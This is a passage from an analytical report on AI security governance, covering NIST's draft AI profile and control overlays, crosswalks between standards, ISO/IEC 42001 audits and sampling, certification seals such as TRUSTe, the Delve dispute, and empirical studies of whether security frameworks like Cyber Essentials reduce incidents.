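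NIST also wants to replace "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." Commenters had complained that nobody knows what standard practices are, and that in regulated industries the phrase could be taken to include safety and quality rules. Some warned that it hides real differences, such as the theft of model weights and attacks through prompts. The new wording only reports what NIST found, but NIST's preferred definition of it still says that the existing security programme is sufficient for AI systems. A rejected version would have reminded organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, integrations and outputs, which might have prompted someone to look for the summarising button.

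NIST discussed these proposals online on 28 April, then held sessions on agents and Zero Trust on 5 May and on the profile's format on 12 May. In mid-November the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the December 2025 draft. The page was titled "Cyber AI Profile" until an executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST hasn't altered documents it had already issued, so the draft keeps its old name. A contract that refers to either name should therefore include the document's number, IR 8596.

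### The overlays are further behind

The control overlays should turn the profile's outcomes into something a tester can check. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the US government's 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it had an outline ready and moved the target for the first draft to the third quarter of that financial year, which ended in June. At the start of December, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed nothing newer than the outline.

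The outline, NIST (2026), covers predictive AI, such as programs that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. NIST plans to cover generative AI next, then publish a volume for AI developers, and cover agents last. It intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. This order is unfortunate for the retailer because its riskiest system is an agent.

For each control, the overlay is to state which stage of a model's life the control applies to, what must already be in place, how to adapt it and which known attack it addresses. The entry on least privilege, for example, applies the usual rule of minimum access rights to services, models and data pipelines as well as users.

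CM-08, the inventory control, isn't among the controls listed for adaptation. NIST assumes that organisations using the overlay already have the standard controls for moderate-impact systems, which include CM-08. But those controls also include least privilege, which NIST adapted anyway. NIST says the list is incomplete and asked for suggestions. Unless CM-08 is added, an organisation could follow the overlay with an inventory that has no field for an agent's permissions.

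NIST builds the overlays by matching controls to its own catalogue of attacks on AI, and it used the 2025 edition. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft of a new edition that concentrates on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The overlay for agents comes last, so it will presumably use the new edition.

### One baseline or rules for each sector

NIST's trouble with priorities is part of a larger disagreement about whether every industry should follow the same standard. The best argument for a common baseline is that attackers and suppliers work across industries. Supplier X might sell its order connector to shops, clinics and insurers, and separate rules for each industry would force it to describe the same connector in several ways. A furniture retailer also has no specialist regulator to write rules for it, so without a general standard it might have no rules to follow.

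The argument for sector rules is that the same failure has different consequences in different sectors. A support assistant that pays one wrong refund costs the retailer up to £100, while a similar agent at a bank might send a customer's savings to a thief. OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gives more weight to consequences than to technical sophistication. In one of its examples, a simple rule-following agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and includes an example of how to sort AI systems into risk tiers.

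A regulator like the OCC also has examiners, who can review a bank's inventory and ask why an agent is missing. NIST can recommend that every company keep an inventory, but it doesn't check whether they do.

However, the number of sector rules is growing. Singapore's financial regulator has proposed its own list of inventory fields. In April 2026 NIST published a plan for a separate profile for critical infrastructure such as energy, water and transport, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which stresses that the plan is an early concept and not binding. A software company that sells to banks in two countries and to a water utility could soon be filling in several versions of the same inventory form.

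The OCC sensibly limits this by telling examiners to add AI questions to banks' existing practices for technology, models and suppliers, rather than treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks don't need a separate statement of how much AI risk they will accept.

The two approaches fit together best if they divide the work. Inventory entries can record the same facts everywhere, because a hospital and a shop both need to know an agent's owner, keys and permissions. How often to check the entry, and which permissions an agent may have at all, should depend on what happens when the agent goes wrong, which sector regulators are better placed to decide. The present texts don't follow this division. NIST's general texts are vague about the fields, which could be the same for every sector, and NIST tried to set common priorities even though these mostly need to differ by sector.

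### Do mappings save work?

Because there are so many standards and checklists, organisations publish mappings, also called crosswalks, that show which items in one correspond to items in another. These are meant to let a company reuse the work it did for one standard when it follows another. NIST expects that mapping SP 800-53 to its documents for AI developers will let developers build on their existing practices.

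A NIST crosswalk links GOVERN 1.6 to five items in ISO/IEC 42001, which cover documenting resources in general, data, tools, computing and people. The retailer's entry for its support assistant already lists the data, the tools and where the assistant runs, so somebody preparing for ISO/IEC 42001 could copy much of it. The item on people would require new work, because it covers the skills the system requires and the inventory lists only an owner.

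The mapping is less reliable in the other direction. A company could do everything in the right-hand column of the crosswalk by documenting all five kinds of resource for every AI system it knows about. It could still lack a full inventory because it had no way to find the systems it doesn't know about. The crosswalk shows that the items are related, but not how far meeting one satisfies the other.

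This gets worse when a reader follows links through several texts. GOVERN 1.6, on inventories of AI systems, is linked to ISO's item on people, which also appears beside GOVERN 3.1, on having diverse teams make decisions. A reader who treated the links as equivalences could conclude that keeping an AI inventory and having diverse teams are the same requirement.

This is unfortunate, because chaining would save the most effort. Mapping every pair of the 12 texts in the table above would be impractical, since it would take 66 crosswalks. Mapping each text to a single common one would take only 11. SP 800-53 is a natural candidate, since NIST already uses it as a common technical foundation, but getting from one of the other texts to another would then depend on two loose mappings.

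Mappings also contain errors and go out of date. NIST based the ISO crosswalk on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, before the standard was published. It labels item B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. Anyone who checks the standard can easily spot the mistake, but the people who most want a crosswalk would rather not consult the standard. NIST will have to recheck the whole crosswalk once it finishes revising the AI framework.

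Mappings probably save time on collecting evidence, since one spreadsheet can serve several questionnaires. They save much less time on deciding whether that evidence is good enough, because each text sets its own threshold. If the hotel chain asks for EN 304 223 and an insurer asks for the CIS Controls, the retailer can send both the same inventory. The hotel chain will look for connections between systems and the insurer will look for the date of the last review, so the security manager could add a column for each.

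## How audits and certificates check adherence

Before ordering the beds, the hotel chain has to decide how far to trust the furniture retailer's AI inventory and the promises that come with it. It can check a promise, such as the support assistant's £100 refund limit, in four ways.

The cheapest check is a self-assessment, in which a retailer's security manager confirms on a form that the company limits the refunds its AI assistant can issue. An attestation adds a director's signature, so a named person is accountable if the limit doesn't exist. For a certification, an outside auditor asks for the written refund rule and for records showing that someone set the limit and reviews it. In a technical test, a tester checks whether the limit works by asking the assistant for a refund above it, such as £101 when the limit is £100.

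Each of these relies less on the retailer's word than the one before, which matters most when the retailer stands to lose by being honest. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, urged California's privacy agency to make auditors independently verify data brokers' conclusions, because the brokers had proved unable to report accurately on themselves.

However, a technical test covers much less than a certification. A tester who fails to get £101 has learned about one limit in one system on one day, while an auditor can see whether the retailer reviews its limits at all. The hotel chain should ask for a test if it is worried about this particular assistant, but a certificate is more useful if it is worried about whatever agents the retailer will buy next year.

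### An ISO/IEC 42001 certification

Suppose the hotel chain asks for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. The retailer first proposes a scope, meaning the activities and AI systems that the audit will cover. It might choose "AI used in customer support", which would leave out the stock forecaster. It also writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls in the standard's annex and gives a reason for using or omitting each one. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, the annex has 38 controls, not the 70 sometimes cited.

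Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit, with Stage 1 covering documents and design. According to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, the auditors compare the documents with the standard and the proposed scope, review how the company assessed its risks and chose its controls, and examine connections to things outside the scope. They can then ask about supplier X, whose connectors serve systems both inside and outside the scope.

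In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff and looks at a sample of records to check whether the retailer does what its documents describe. The retailer has only four AI systems, so the auditor could look at all of them, but a bigger company's auditor has to choose which ones to examine.

Suppose the auditor finds that nobody did the review of the assistant's permissions due on 1 February. The retailer must do the review (the correction) and address the reason people forgot it (the corrective action), perhaps by naming a deputy to do the job when the owner is away. Under TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification procedure* (2026), which covers management systems in general, the certification body must accept both before it issues a certificate. A fault like this will therefore usually delay the certificate rather than prevent it.

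The certificate lasts three years, and auditors return for a surveillance visit at least once per calendar year until the next full audit. TÜV NORD's clients have to report major changes to the management system before each visit. But the day after the auditors leave, the retailer could give the assistant a tool for cancelling orders. This might not count as a major change to the management system, so a year could pass before an auditor noticed. Complaints might prompt an earlier check, since IAS (2021), which accredits certification bodies, says a certifier can consider complaints about a client when planning its audits.

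Accreditation bodies re-examine certifiers every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. Since July 2025, bodies that certify AI management systems have also had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. It sets rules on conflicts of interest, audit length, sampling at companies with many sites, and suspending or withdrawing certificates (ISO, 2025).

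### What a buyer learns from the certificate

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI. IEC (2025) describes certification as an outside body's assessment of a management system. ISO also mentions schemes for AI products under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

The hotel chain therefore learns from the retailer's certificate that an accredited body found a working process for handling AI risks in customer support. It doesn't learn whether anyone tried a prompt injection on the assistant, or how well the rented model would resist one. The model's developer may have its own certificate, but that would cover the developer's management processes. Both certificates could remain valid even if the developer released a version that is easier to trick and the retailer switched to it.

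The buyer should at least read the certificate's scope. If it covers only customer support, the auditors may never have looked at the server where the analyst installed the complaint sorter.

### Sampling from an incomplete list

An auditor has to choose a sample from a list, which the company usually supplies. The hotel chain knew of 152 AI systems but estimated that it had 200. Suppose the estimate was exactly right and an auditor checks whether the systems have access controls, meaning limits on who and what can use them.

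| | Systems | Without access controls | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 152 | 8 | 5% |
| Unlisted | 48 | 24 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 32 | 16% |

The unlisted systems have a much higher fault rate in this example because nobody on the security team chose controls for them.

The auditor picks 25 of the listed systems at random. The chance that the first has access controls is 144/152. If it does, the chance for the second is 143/151, and so on. The chance that all 25 have them is

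144/152 × 143/151 × … × 120/128 ≈ 0.23

so the auditor has about a 77% chance of finding at least one fault. That is a respectable test of the listed systems, and over many such samples the average fault rate would be the correct 5%. The rate for the whole company is 16%.

Checking more of the listed systems wouldn't fix this. An auditor who checked all 152 would find 8 faults and miss the 24 in unlisted systems. A random sample of just 25 from all 200 systems would have a 99% chance of including at least one fault, and would include four on average.

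An auditor who sees only the fault rate will also prefer a company that deletes faulty systems from its inventory to one that searches for unlisted systems and adds them. If the chain searches thoroughly before the audit and lists the other 48 systems, its measured fault rate rises from 5% to 16%. Deleting the 8 faulty systems from the inventory instead would reduce the rate to zero without making anything safer.

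### How to test whether the list is complete

An auditor can find systems missing from an inventory by taking systems named in other records and checking that each one is listed. Financial auditors find unrecorded debts in much the same way, by checking that each supplier's invoice appears in the accounts.

A random sample of ten of the hotel chain's 200 systems would have about a 94% chance of including at least one that was missing from the inventory, but an auditor can't draw that sample because nobody has a list of all 200. The auditor instead needs a record that the company didn't use to build its inventory. The chain used network logs and access grants, so an auditor who checks the inventory against those logs will find every system listed and may wrongly conclude that the inventory is complete. Expense claims or a code search would be better. The auditor should also get the records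 directly from the finance department or the programmers, because a security manager who prepares the extract could edit it first.

With a director's permission, the auditor can also ask a few employees to sign up for harmless AI tools and see which ones reach the inventory. If seven out of ten appear within a month, the chain probably finds most tools of that kind, though ten is too few for a precise figure. This tests how the chain searches for tools, so it's useful even if the current list happens to be good.

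A narrow scope can defeat both tests, because the company can reply that the missing system was never part of the audit.

### Who pays the auditor

The company being audited normally pays for the audit and proposes its scope. A strict certifier risks losing customers to a lenient one. The buyers who rely on the certificate pay nothing for the audit and rarely see it.

In the 2000s, organisations such as TRUSTe sold "trust" seals, which websites displayed to show that they handled visitors' data properly. The classic study of these seals, Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), asked whether less trustworthy sites were more likely to get one. This problem is called adverse selection, and insurers face it when bad drivers are the keenest to buy insurance. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy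 ones.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It gave each sign-up form a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. The study covered roughly half a million popular sites:

| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
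| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. The effect was weaker but still there when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, so it probably didn't arise only because complicated sites were more likely to buy seals and had more ways to fail the tests.

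The seal also seems to have become less reliable as more sites adopted it. None of the 28 sites that had it in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. The 3.4% figure is below 5.4% because it includes less popular sites. Edelman judged the early sites by their later behaviour, though, so some bad ones may have closed before anyone could test them.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor didn't test whether sites followed TRUSTe's rules. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right, since a certifier can make sites improve their privacy policies without keeping out spyware makers. TRUSTe's enforcement after certification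 is harder to defend. Edelman cites only two revoked certificates in TRUSTe's first ten years, and TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, yet only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of TRUSTe's problem. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, whereas BBBOnLine required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. So a certificate can be useful even when the certified company pays for it, if the certifier checks applicants. BBBOnLine's seal was slow to obtain and never became popular, with only 631 certificates issued, and it later closed to new applicants.

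Judging by its rules, ISO/IEC 42001 looks more like BBBOnLine, because its auditors are accredited and visit every year. A comparison like Edelman's would be needed to find out whether certified companies are safer than uncertified ones.

### The dispute over Delve

Companies can now buy software that prepares them for audits, which adds another business with an interest in a quick pass. Delve, an American startup valued at $300 million, sold such software for SOC 2 reports, among others. In a SOC 2 report, an accountancy firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls. (Accountants call this an attestation too, although an outside firm signs it.)

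*The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's article in the business magazine Inc., reports that on 18 March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve of fabricating evidence of board meetings and tests. The accuser also alleged that the reports Delve's clients received were nearly identical and came from auditors who approved them without proper checks. The startup investor Y Combinator later removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

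Delve denies the allegations, and its founders call them a smear campaign. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, that its templates are only starting points, and that reports naturally overlap when companies adopt the same controls. Delve later offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests (simulated attacks). Sherry mentions speculation that the author has ties to a competitor. Neither Sherry nor The Tech independently confirmed the allegations.

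The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, thinks some firms rely too heavily on software like Delve's, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Firms in the AICPA's review programme have their work reviewed once every three years (AICPA's *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers who suspect a problem to compare several of a firm's SOC 2 reports, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures are identical because the firm didn't adapt them to each client, the work fails professional standards. Delve has a point that two companies can properly share a list of controls, but identical risk assessments for companies as different as a hospital's supplier and a furniture shop would be much harder to justify.

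### The case for certificates

The hotel chain may have hundreds of suppliers and can't audit them all. The retailer doesn't want a different customer's auditor visiting every week. One certificate that many buyers accept saves both of them work, and it lets a careful supplier stand out if careless suppliers find it harder to get.

Preparing for an audit also exposes gaps. A retailer that has to show an auditor its inventory will probably start asking staff what they have installed. BSI (2025), which certifies companies, sells a preliminary assessment that looks for weaknesses before the formal audit, and TRUSTe claimed that every certified site had to change something, but both are describing their own products. Wispr Flow, one of Delve's clients, audited itself after the allegations and found gaps between its policies and its practices, according to Sherry.

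Researchers have also tried to measure the value of certificates through event studies, which compare a company's share price around the date of some news with the price expected from the wider market's movements. In *The stock market impact of information security investments*, Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that share prices tended to rise after 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a basic British certificate, but tended to fall after 76 awards of ISO/IEC 27001, the more demanding international standard. An earlier study of 111 American announcements, which they cite, instead found an average gain of 0.72% for ISO/IEC 27001 over the day of the announcement and the day before.

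Even if these results agreed, they would measure what investors expect a company to earn, and a certificate can affect that without making the company more secure. Many British government departments buy only from suppliers with Cyber Essentials, so investors may have expected certified companies to sell more. Malliouris and Simpson also cite a study in which share prices rose after security investments that a company could exploit commercially and fell after investments meant only to improve security. If investors react like that, a company's share price could fall after a certification that made the company more secure.

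## Whether voluntary frameworks reduce security incidents

The hotel chain wants to know whether a supplier that follows a security framework is less likely to lose its data, which can't be judged from investors' reactions. The most obvious test, comparing incident counts at companies that follow a framework with counts at companies that don't, can be badly wrong and sometimes gives the opposite of the true answer.

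### Why counting incidents can mislead

Many companies buy security after an attack. Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, studied 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) They paired each one with an organisation of similar size in the same industry that hadn't reported an attack. Then they used a commercial database of installed products to count how many of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework's five original functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) each organisation covered with at least one product. The averages were:

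| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked in 2019 or 2020 | 1.54 | 2.42 |
| Not attacked | 1.51 | 1.93 |

In 2018, before the attacks, the organisations that were later attacked were almost identical to those that were not. By 2022, the attacked organisations had broader security, and an analyst with only that year's figures might conclude that it had done them no good.

That similarity is a little discouraging, because if owning more kinds of security product prevented ransomware, the organisations that escaped it should have had broader coverage in 2018. But 102 pairs are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the database records which products a company has installed, not whether anyone reads their alerts.

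The timing of security investment also seems to matter in hospitals. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, cites one American study in which hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Another study separated investments made before any breach from later ones, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to be breached afterwards.

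Frameworks can also look more effective than they are, because careful companies are more likely to adopt them. A retailer whose directors worry about security will probably train its staff and question its suppliers with or without a framework. If it adopts one and has few incidents, the framework may have contributed little to that result.

Better monitoring makes a framework look less effective than it is. Suppose 100 retailers follow a framework and have 20 break-ins a year, of which they detect 16 because they keep good logs. Another 100 similar retailers follow no framework and have 30 break-ins, but detect only 12. The framework has cut break-ins by a third, but a survey would show a third more at the retailers that follow it.

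An experiment could avoid most of these problems. A government could offer free help with a framework to a randomly chosen half of a group of companies, and have the same outside team check all of them for break-ins. Gandal and colleagues would like to see field experiments, but had to rely on a survey for their own study.

### The Israeli survey

Israel's statistics bureau and its National Cyber Directorate ran an unusually good survey of private firms with more than ten employees. They sent it to 2,500 firms, and 2,020 replied because the law required an answer. The survey asked which of 20 security precautions each firm used and whether it had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months.

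Gandal, Moore, Riordan and Barnir analysed the 993 firms that knew about security guidance the directorate issued in June 2017. Of these, 384 (39%) said they had fully implemented it. Among all 993 firms, 46% had handled an attack.

In a simple comparison that adjusted for the size and type of firm, Gandal and colleagues found that each extra precaution was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the probability of an incident, rather than the expected decrease. They think this is because firms add precautions after an attack, and because the firms most attractive to attackers take the most precautions.

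To get around this, they used an instrument, which is something that changes how many controls a firm has and affects incidents only through those controls. A lottery would be one example. Suppose the Israeli government had drawn firms at random and installed security controls for the winners. A firm's chance of winning wouldn't depend on how careful it was or whether anyone had attacked it, so if the winners later had fewer incidents, the controls would be the likely reason.

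Israel held no such lottery, so Gandal and colleagues used each firm's answer about the 2017 guidance. The survey asked only about incidents from 2019 or later, so a firm that had implemented the guidance had probably put its controls in place before those incidents.

The result reversed with this instrument. In the first version of the study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), four basic controls cut the estimated probability of an incident from 69% to 21%. These were strong passwords, prompt updates, several backups with one kept off site, and malware detection software. The estimate applies to firms outside high-tech and high-risk industries that have high revenues and many workers but little internet presence.

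The later, peer-reviewed version uses six controls, dropping backups and adding two-factor login, encryption and the use of software that its maker still supports. For large, high-revenue firms that sell online and use cloud services, Gandal and colleagues estimate a fall from 80% to 42%.

### How a gap of 6 points becomes 38

Both results are surprisingly large for such ordinary precautions. The coefficients in the later version show where the 38-point fall comes from:

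1. Firms that said they had fully implemented the guidance were about 15 points more likely than the others to have all six controls, after adjusting for size, industry and use of the internet.
2. They were also about 6 points less likely to have handled an incident.
3. The method assumes that the six controls explain this whole gap. If 15 more firms in every 100 have the controls and 6 fewer have an incident, the controls must prevent an incident at 6 out of 15 of those firms. With unrounded figures, that is 38%.

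The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumption in the last step. If firms that follow guidance avoid some incidents for other reasons, the calculation also attributes that reduction to the controls and multiplies it by about six and a half. A reduction of only 3 points for other reasons would account for half of the result.

There are other plausible reasons. The guidance is more than 140 pages long, and Gandal and colleagues doubt that every firm that said it had implemented the guidance followed all of it. They treat the claim as a sign of vigilance, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the precautions a firm takes. But a vigilant firm probably also trains its staff and sets up the same controls better, and the survey recorded only whether a firm took each precaution, not how well. The first version adds to this doubt because its bundle of controls includes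 backups, which help a company recover from an attack but can't prevent one. The bundle may therefore partly measure vigilance.

Gandal and colleagues have some good replies. The firms that implemented the guidance looked much like the others in size, industry and use of the internet. Some may have adopted it because of an attack, and vigilant firms notice more attacks. Both effects would make the estimate understate the benefit.

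They also point to the share of firms that had handled an incident in each of four groups:

| | All six controls | Not all six |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented the guidance | 47% | 38% |
| Did not | 65% | 41% |

Firms with all six controls had more incidents in both rows, but the difference was much bigger in the second row. One would expect this if many firms in that row had added their controls after an attack.

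Even if the instrument is sound, the direction of the result is more believable than its size. The estimated fall of 38 percentage points is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5, so the data don't quite rule out that the controls had no effect. The model also subtracts the same 38 points from every firm's risk. A small firm with no cloud services or online sales starts at about 26%, so its predicted risk with all six controls would be below zero.

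This survey's definition of "incident" included failed attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm, so the study can't show how much harm the controls prevented.

### Controls are not frameworks

The Israeli study estimates the effect of having controls, not of adopting a framework that includes them. A company can do one without the other. Gandal and colleagues are themselves critical of frameworks, which they think encourage companies to measure compliance instead of security. They cite interviews with 40 security executives, most of whose companies had adopted a framework. These companies generally didn't calculate how much their controls reduced their losses.

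A simpler comparison in the same data is probably more useful for judging frameworks, because it concerns the effect of following a document. Of the firms that said they had fully implemented the government's guidance, 42% had handled an incident, compared with 49% of the other firms that knew about it. The rate is about one-seventh lower, a much smaller difference than the fall from 69% to 21%. Careful firms chose to implement the guidance, so the guidance itself may not account for all of the difference.

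The study also doesn't test inventories. None of the six controls is a list of systems, although a company has to know about a server to update it. Inventories would be hard to test with product data, because only 3.7% of the firms in the database that Hajizada and colleagues used had a product for managing IT assets. Product data would also miss any inventory kept in a spreadsheet.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

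Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme should be easier to judge, because it requires a short list of controls and someone checks them. It began in 2014, after government investigators studied attacks on several large organisations. According to Anne W in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, the attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and at least one of five controls would have stopped them from getting further. The five controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, malware protection and prompt updates.

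For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a company fills in an online assessment, its board signs it off, and an outside assessor reviews it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

The most quoted evidence for the scheme is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK cyber security minister Feryal Clark said this and similar evidence could now "prove" that the scheme works.

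Anne W attributes the 92% figure to the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate, and describes the comparison group only as organisations without a certificate. An earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, based on 2022 data, came from comparing certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. The 92% figure may use the same method, but Anne W doesn't mention one.

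Companies with the same insurance policy may still differ in other ways. Certified companies may have been more careful even before certification. They also get the insurance automatically, so some may forget they have it and never claim. Companies that chose to buy the same policy presumably remember it, and may have bought it because they expected trouble. Claims are also only a rough guide to incidents, since a company may handle a small one without claiming.

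Still, 92% is a large difference. If 100 out of 10,000 uncertified policyholders make a claim, only 8 out of 10,000 certified ones do. If careful companies would have made only a quarter as many claims anyway, that would account for the fall from 100 to 25, and the scheme would have to account for the further fall from 25 to 8, a cut of about two-thirds. Carefulness and forgotten policies would need extraordinarily large effects to explain the whole difference, so the scheme probably does prevent some claims. But the furniture retailer can't assume that a certificate will cut its own risk by 92%.

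Matching the insurer's claims to companies' certificate applications would be a fairly easy way to test whether carefulness is the main explanation for the 92%. Applicants give a reason for certifying, and according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), about 29% of certificates in the year to June 2026 went to companies that needed one for a contract, regulator, insurer or grant. (CyberSmart sells certification, but it took the figures from government data.) These companies didn't certify just because they were careful, so if they claim as rarely as the companies that volunteered, carefulness can't be the main explanation.

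The government can't tell from its own records whether organisations that adopt the scheme have fewer incidents. In December 2025 an MP asked how many organisations had reported incidents in the past year and how many of those had already adopted the scheme. *Cybercrime* (Narayan, 2025), the minister's written answer, states that the department knows which organisations have certificates but has no data on whether they reported an incident. It then cites the 92% figure.

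### What the 2024 evaluation measured

The department paid for an evaluation. In late 2023 the research company Pye Tait surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. It mostly asked for opinions and decided not to use the number of successful attacks as a measure, because attacks may be rare and organisations are reluctant to admit to them.

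Of the scheme's users, 82% were confident that its controls protected them against common threats, and 85% believed that it had improved their understanding of the risks. However, organisations that had never been through the scheme were about as confident in their own security. DSIT attributes this to overconfidence, which is plausible, but if so, the confidence of certified organisations isn't very good evidence that they are secure either.

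The samples weren't closely comparable either. Certification bodies passed the survey on to their customers, and nobody knows how many bodies sent it or how many customers received it. For the other group, interviewers contacted 8,845 organisations to get 491 telephone responses. Pye Tait weighted the second group to match the first by size and by nation within the UK, but couldn't match them in more detail.

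The certification scheme's users thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without it. If they are right, the low rate of claims is mostly due to the controls, and the scheme itself contributed little. But people may well give flattering answers to such a question, and some users told interviewers that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

The evaluation also surveyed 53 organisations that had certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 but not for Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. A company can apparently run a certified security programme and still lack some basic protections. If the hotel chain is worried about common attacks, it might therefore learn more from a simple certificate that covers specific controls than from a more ambitious one that covers management.

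There is better evidence that the controls work when a company applies them properly. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, who judged that the five controls would deal with 99% of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized companies, the same lead author found 137 relevant flaws. The controls dealt with 69% of these fully and 29% partly. Both studies assess flaws, not attacks, so they can't show how often certified companies have incidents. They also predate the wide use of language models. Installing updates promptly would help protect the server that runs the retailer's complaint sorter, but none of the five controls would stop a customer from typing a prompt injection into the support assistant.

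### How few companies take part

A scheme can protect its members but make almost no difference to a country if few organisations join. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, under 1%, held a certificate in February 2024. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, told The Record that such low take-up made it hard to know whether the scheme was value for money.

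The number has grown since. Companies obtained 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, about 20% more than a year earlier. (The official total of 61,430 counts companies with Cyber Essentials Plus twice, because they need the basic certificate as well.) That is still under 1% of all British businesses, though most of those have no employees. CyberSmart prefers to compare the certificates with businesses that do have employees:

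| Size of business | Certificates as a share of businesses |
|---|---|
| 250 or more employees | 52% |
| 50 to 249 | 24% |
| 10 to 49 | 7.4% |
| Under 10 | 1.4% |
| All with employees | 3.3% |

The true shares are somewhat lower, because one company can hold several certificates. The retailer has 600 staff, which puts it in the only size group where about half of companies have a certificate.

Even if the scheme caused the entire 92% difference in claims, certifying 3% of employers could prevent only about 3% of claims across all employers, assuming the certified companies would otherwise have claimed as often as the rest. The controls are more common than the certificates; in a 2023 government survey that DSIT cites, a fifth of businesses reported having all five. Some of the uncertified companies in the insurance comparison therefore probably had the same controls, which would make the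 comparison understate their benefit.

### Studies of broader frameworks

There is less evidence on frameworks that cover a company's whole security programme, and most of it is weaker. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which found that ISO/IEC 27001 had mixed effects on their technical security.

The most encouraging result concerns a framework for internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts and operations in order. The framework is published by COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing bodies, and isn't mainly about security. However, its 2013 edition, which replaced one from 1992, could extend those checks further into computer systems. Tadesse, Walton and Zhang (2026), in *COSO Framework Adoption and Cybersecurity Breaches*, found that companies that adopted the 2013 edition had a lower risk of a breach for up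 to three years afterwards. They also found evidence that the new edition helped companies identify serious weaknesses in their IT before a breach happened.

The companies adopted the framework before those breaches, so a reaction to them can't explain the result. General carefulness still might, since a company that keeps its accounting controls up to date probably looks after its servers too. But the finding about weaknesses at least suggests that the framework could help by making somebody look for problems, record them and report them to people who can pay for repairs. The same routine would suit an AI inventory.

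A series of studies of American healthcare organisations provides tentative evidence about NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The 2024 study had 58 respondents. Those that used the framework as their main one reported that their cyber insurance premiums grew a third more slowly than those of other organisations, according to the American Hospital Association, which helped to produce the study (AHA, 2024). For example, if premiums rose by 9% at other organisations, they rose by 6% at those using the framework.

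Insurers base premiums on what they expect to pay out, so slower premium growth could mean that they expect fewer incidents. It could also mean that insurers give credit for the framework because they believe it works, or that organisations with good security departments negotiate better. About 34 of the 58 organisations used the framework, which leaves only about 24 for comparison, so a few unusual contracts could have produced the difference.

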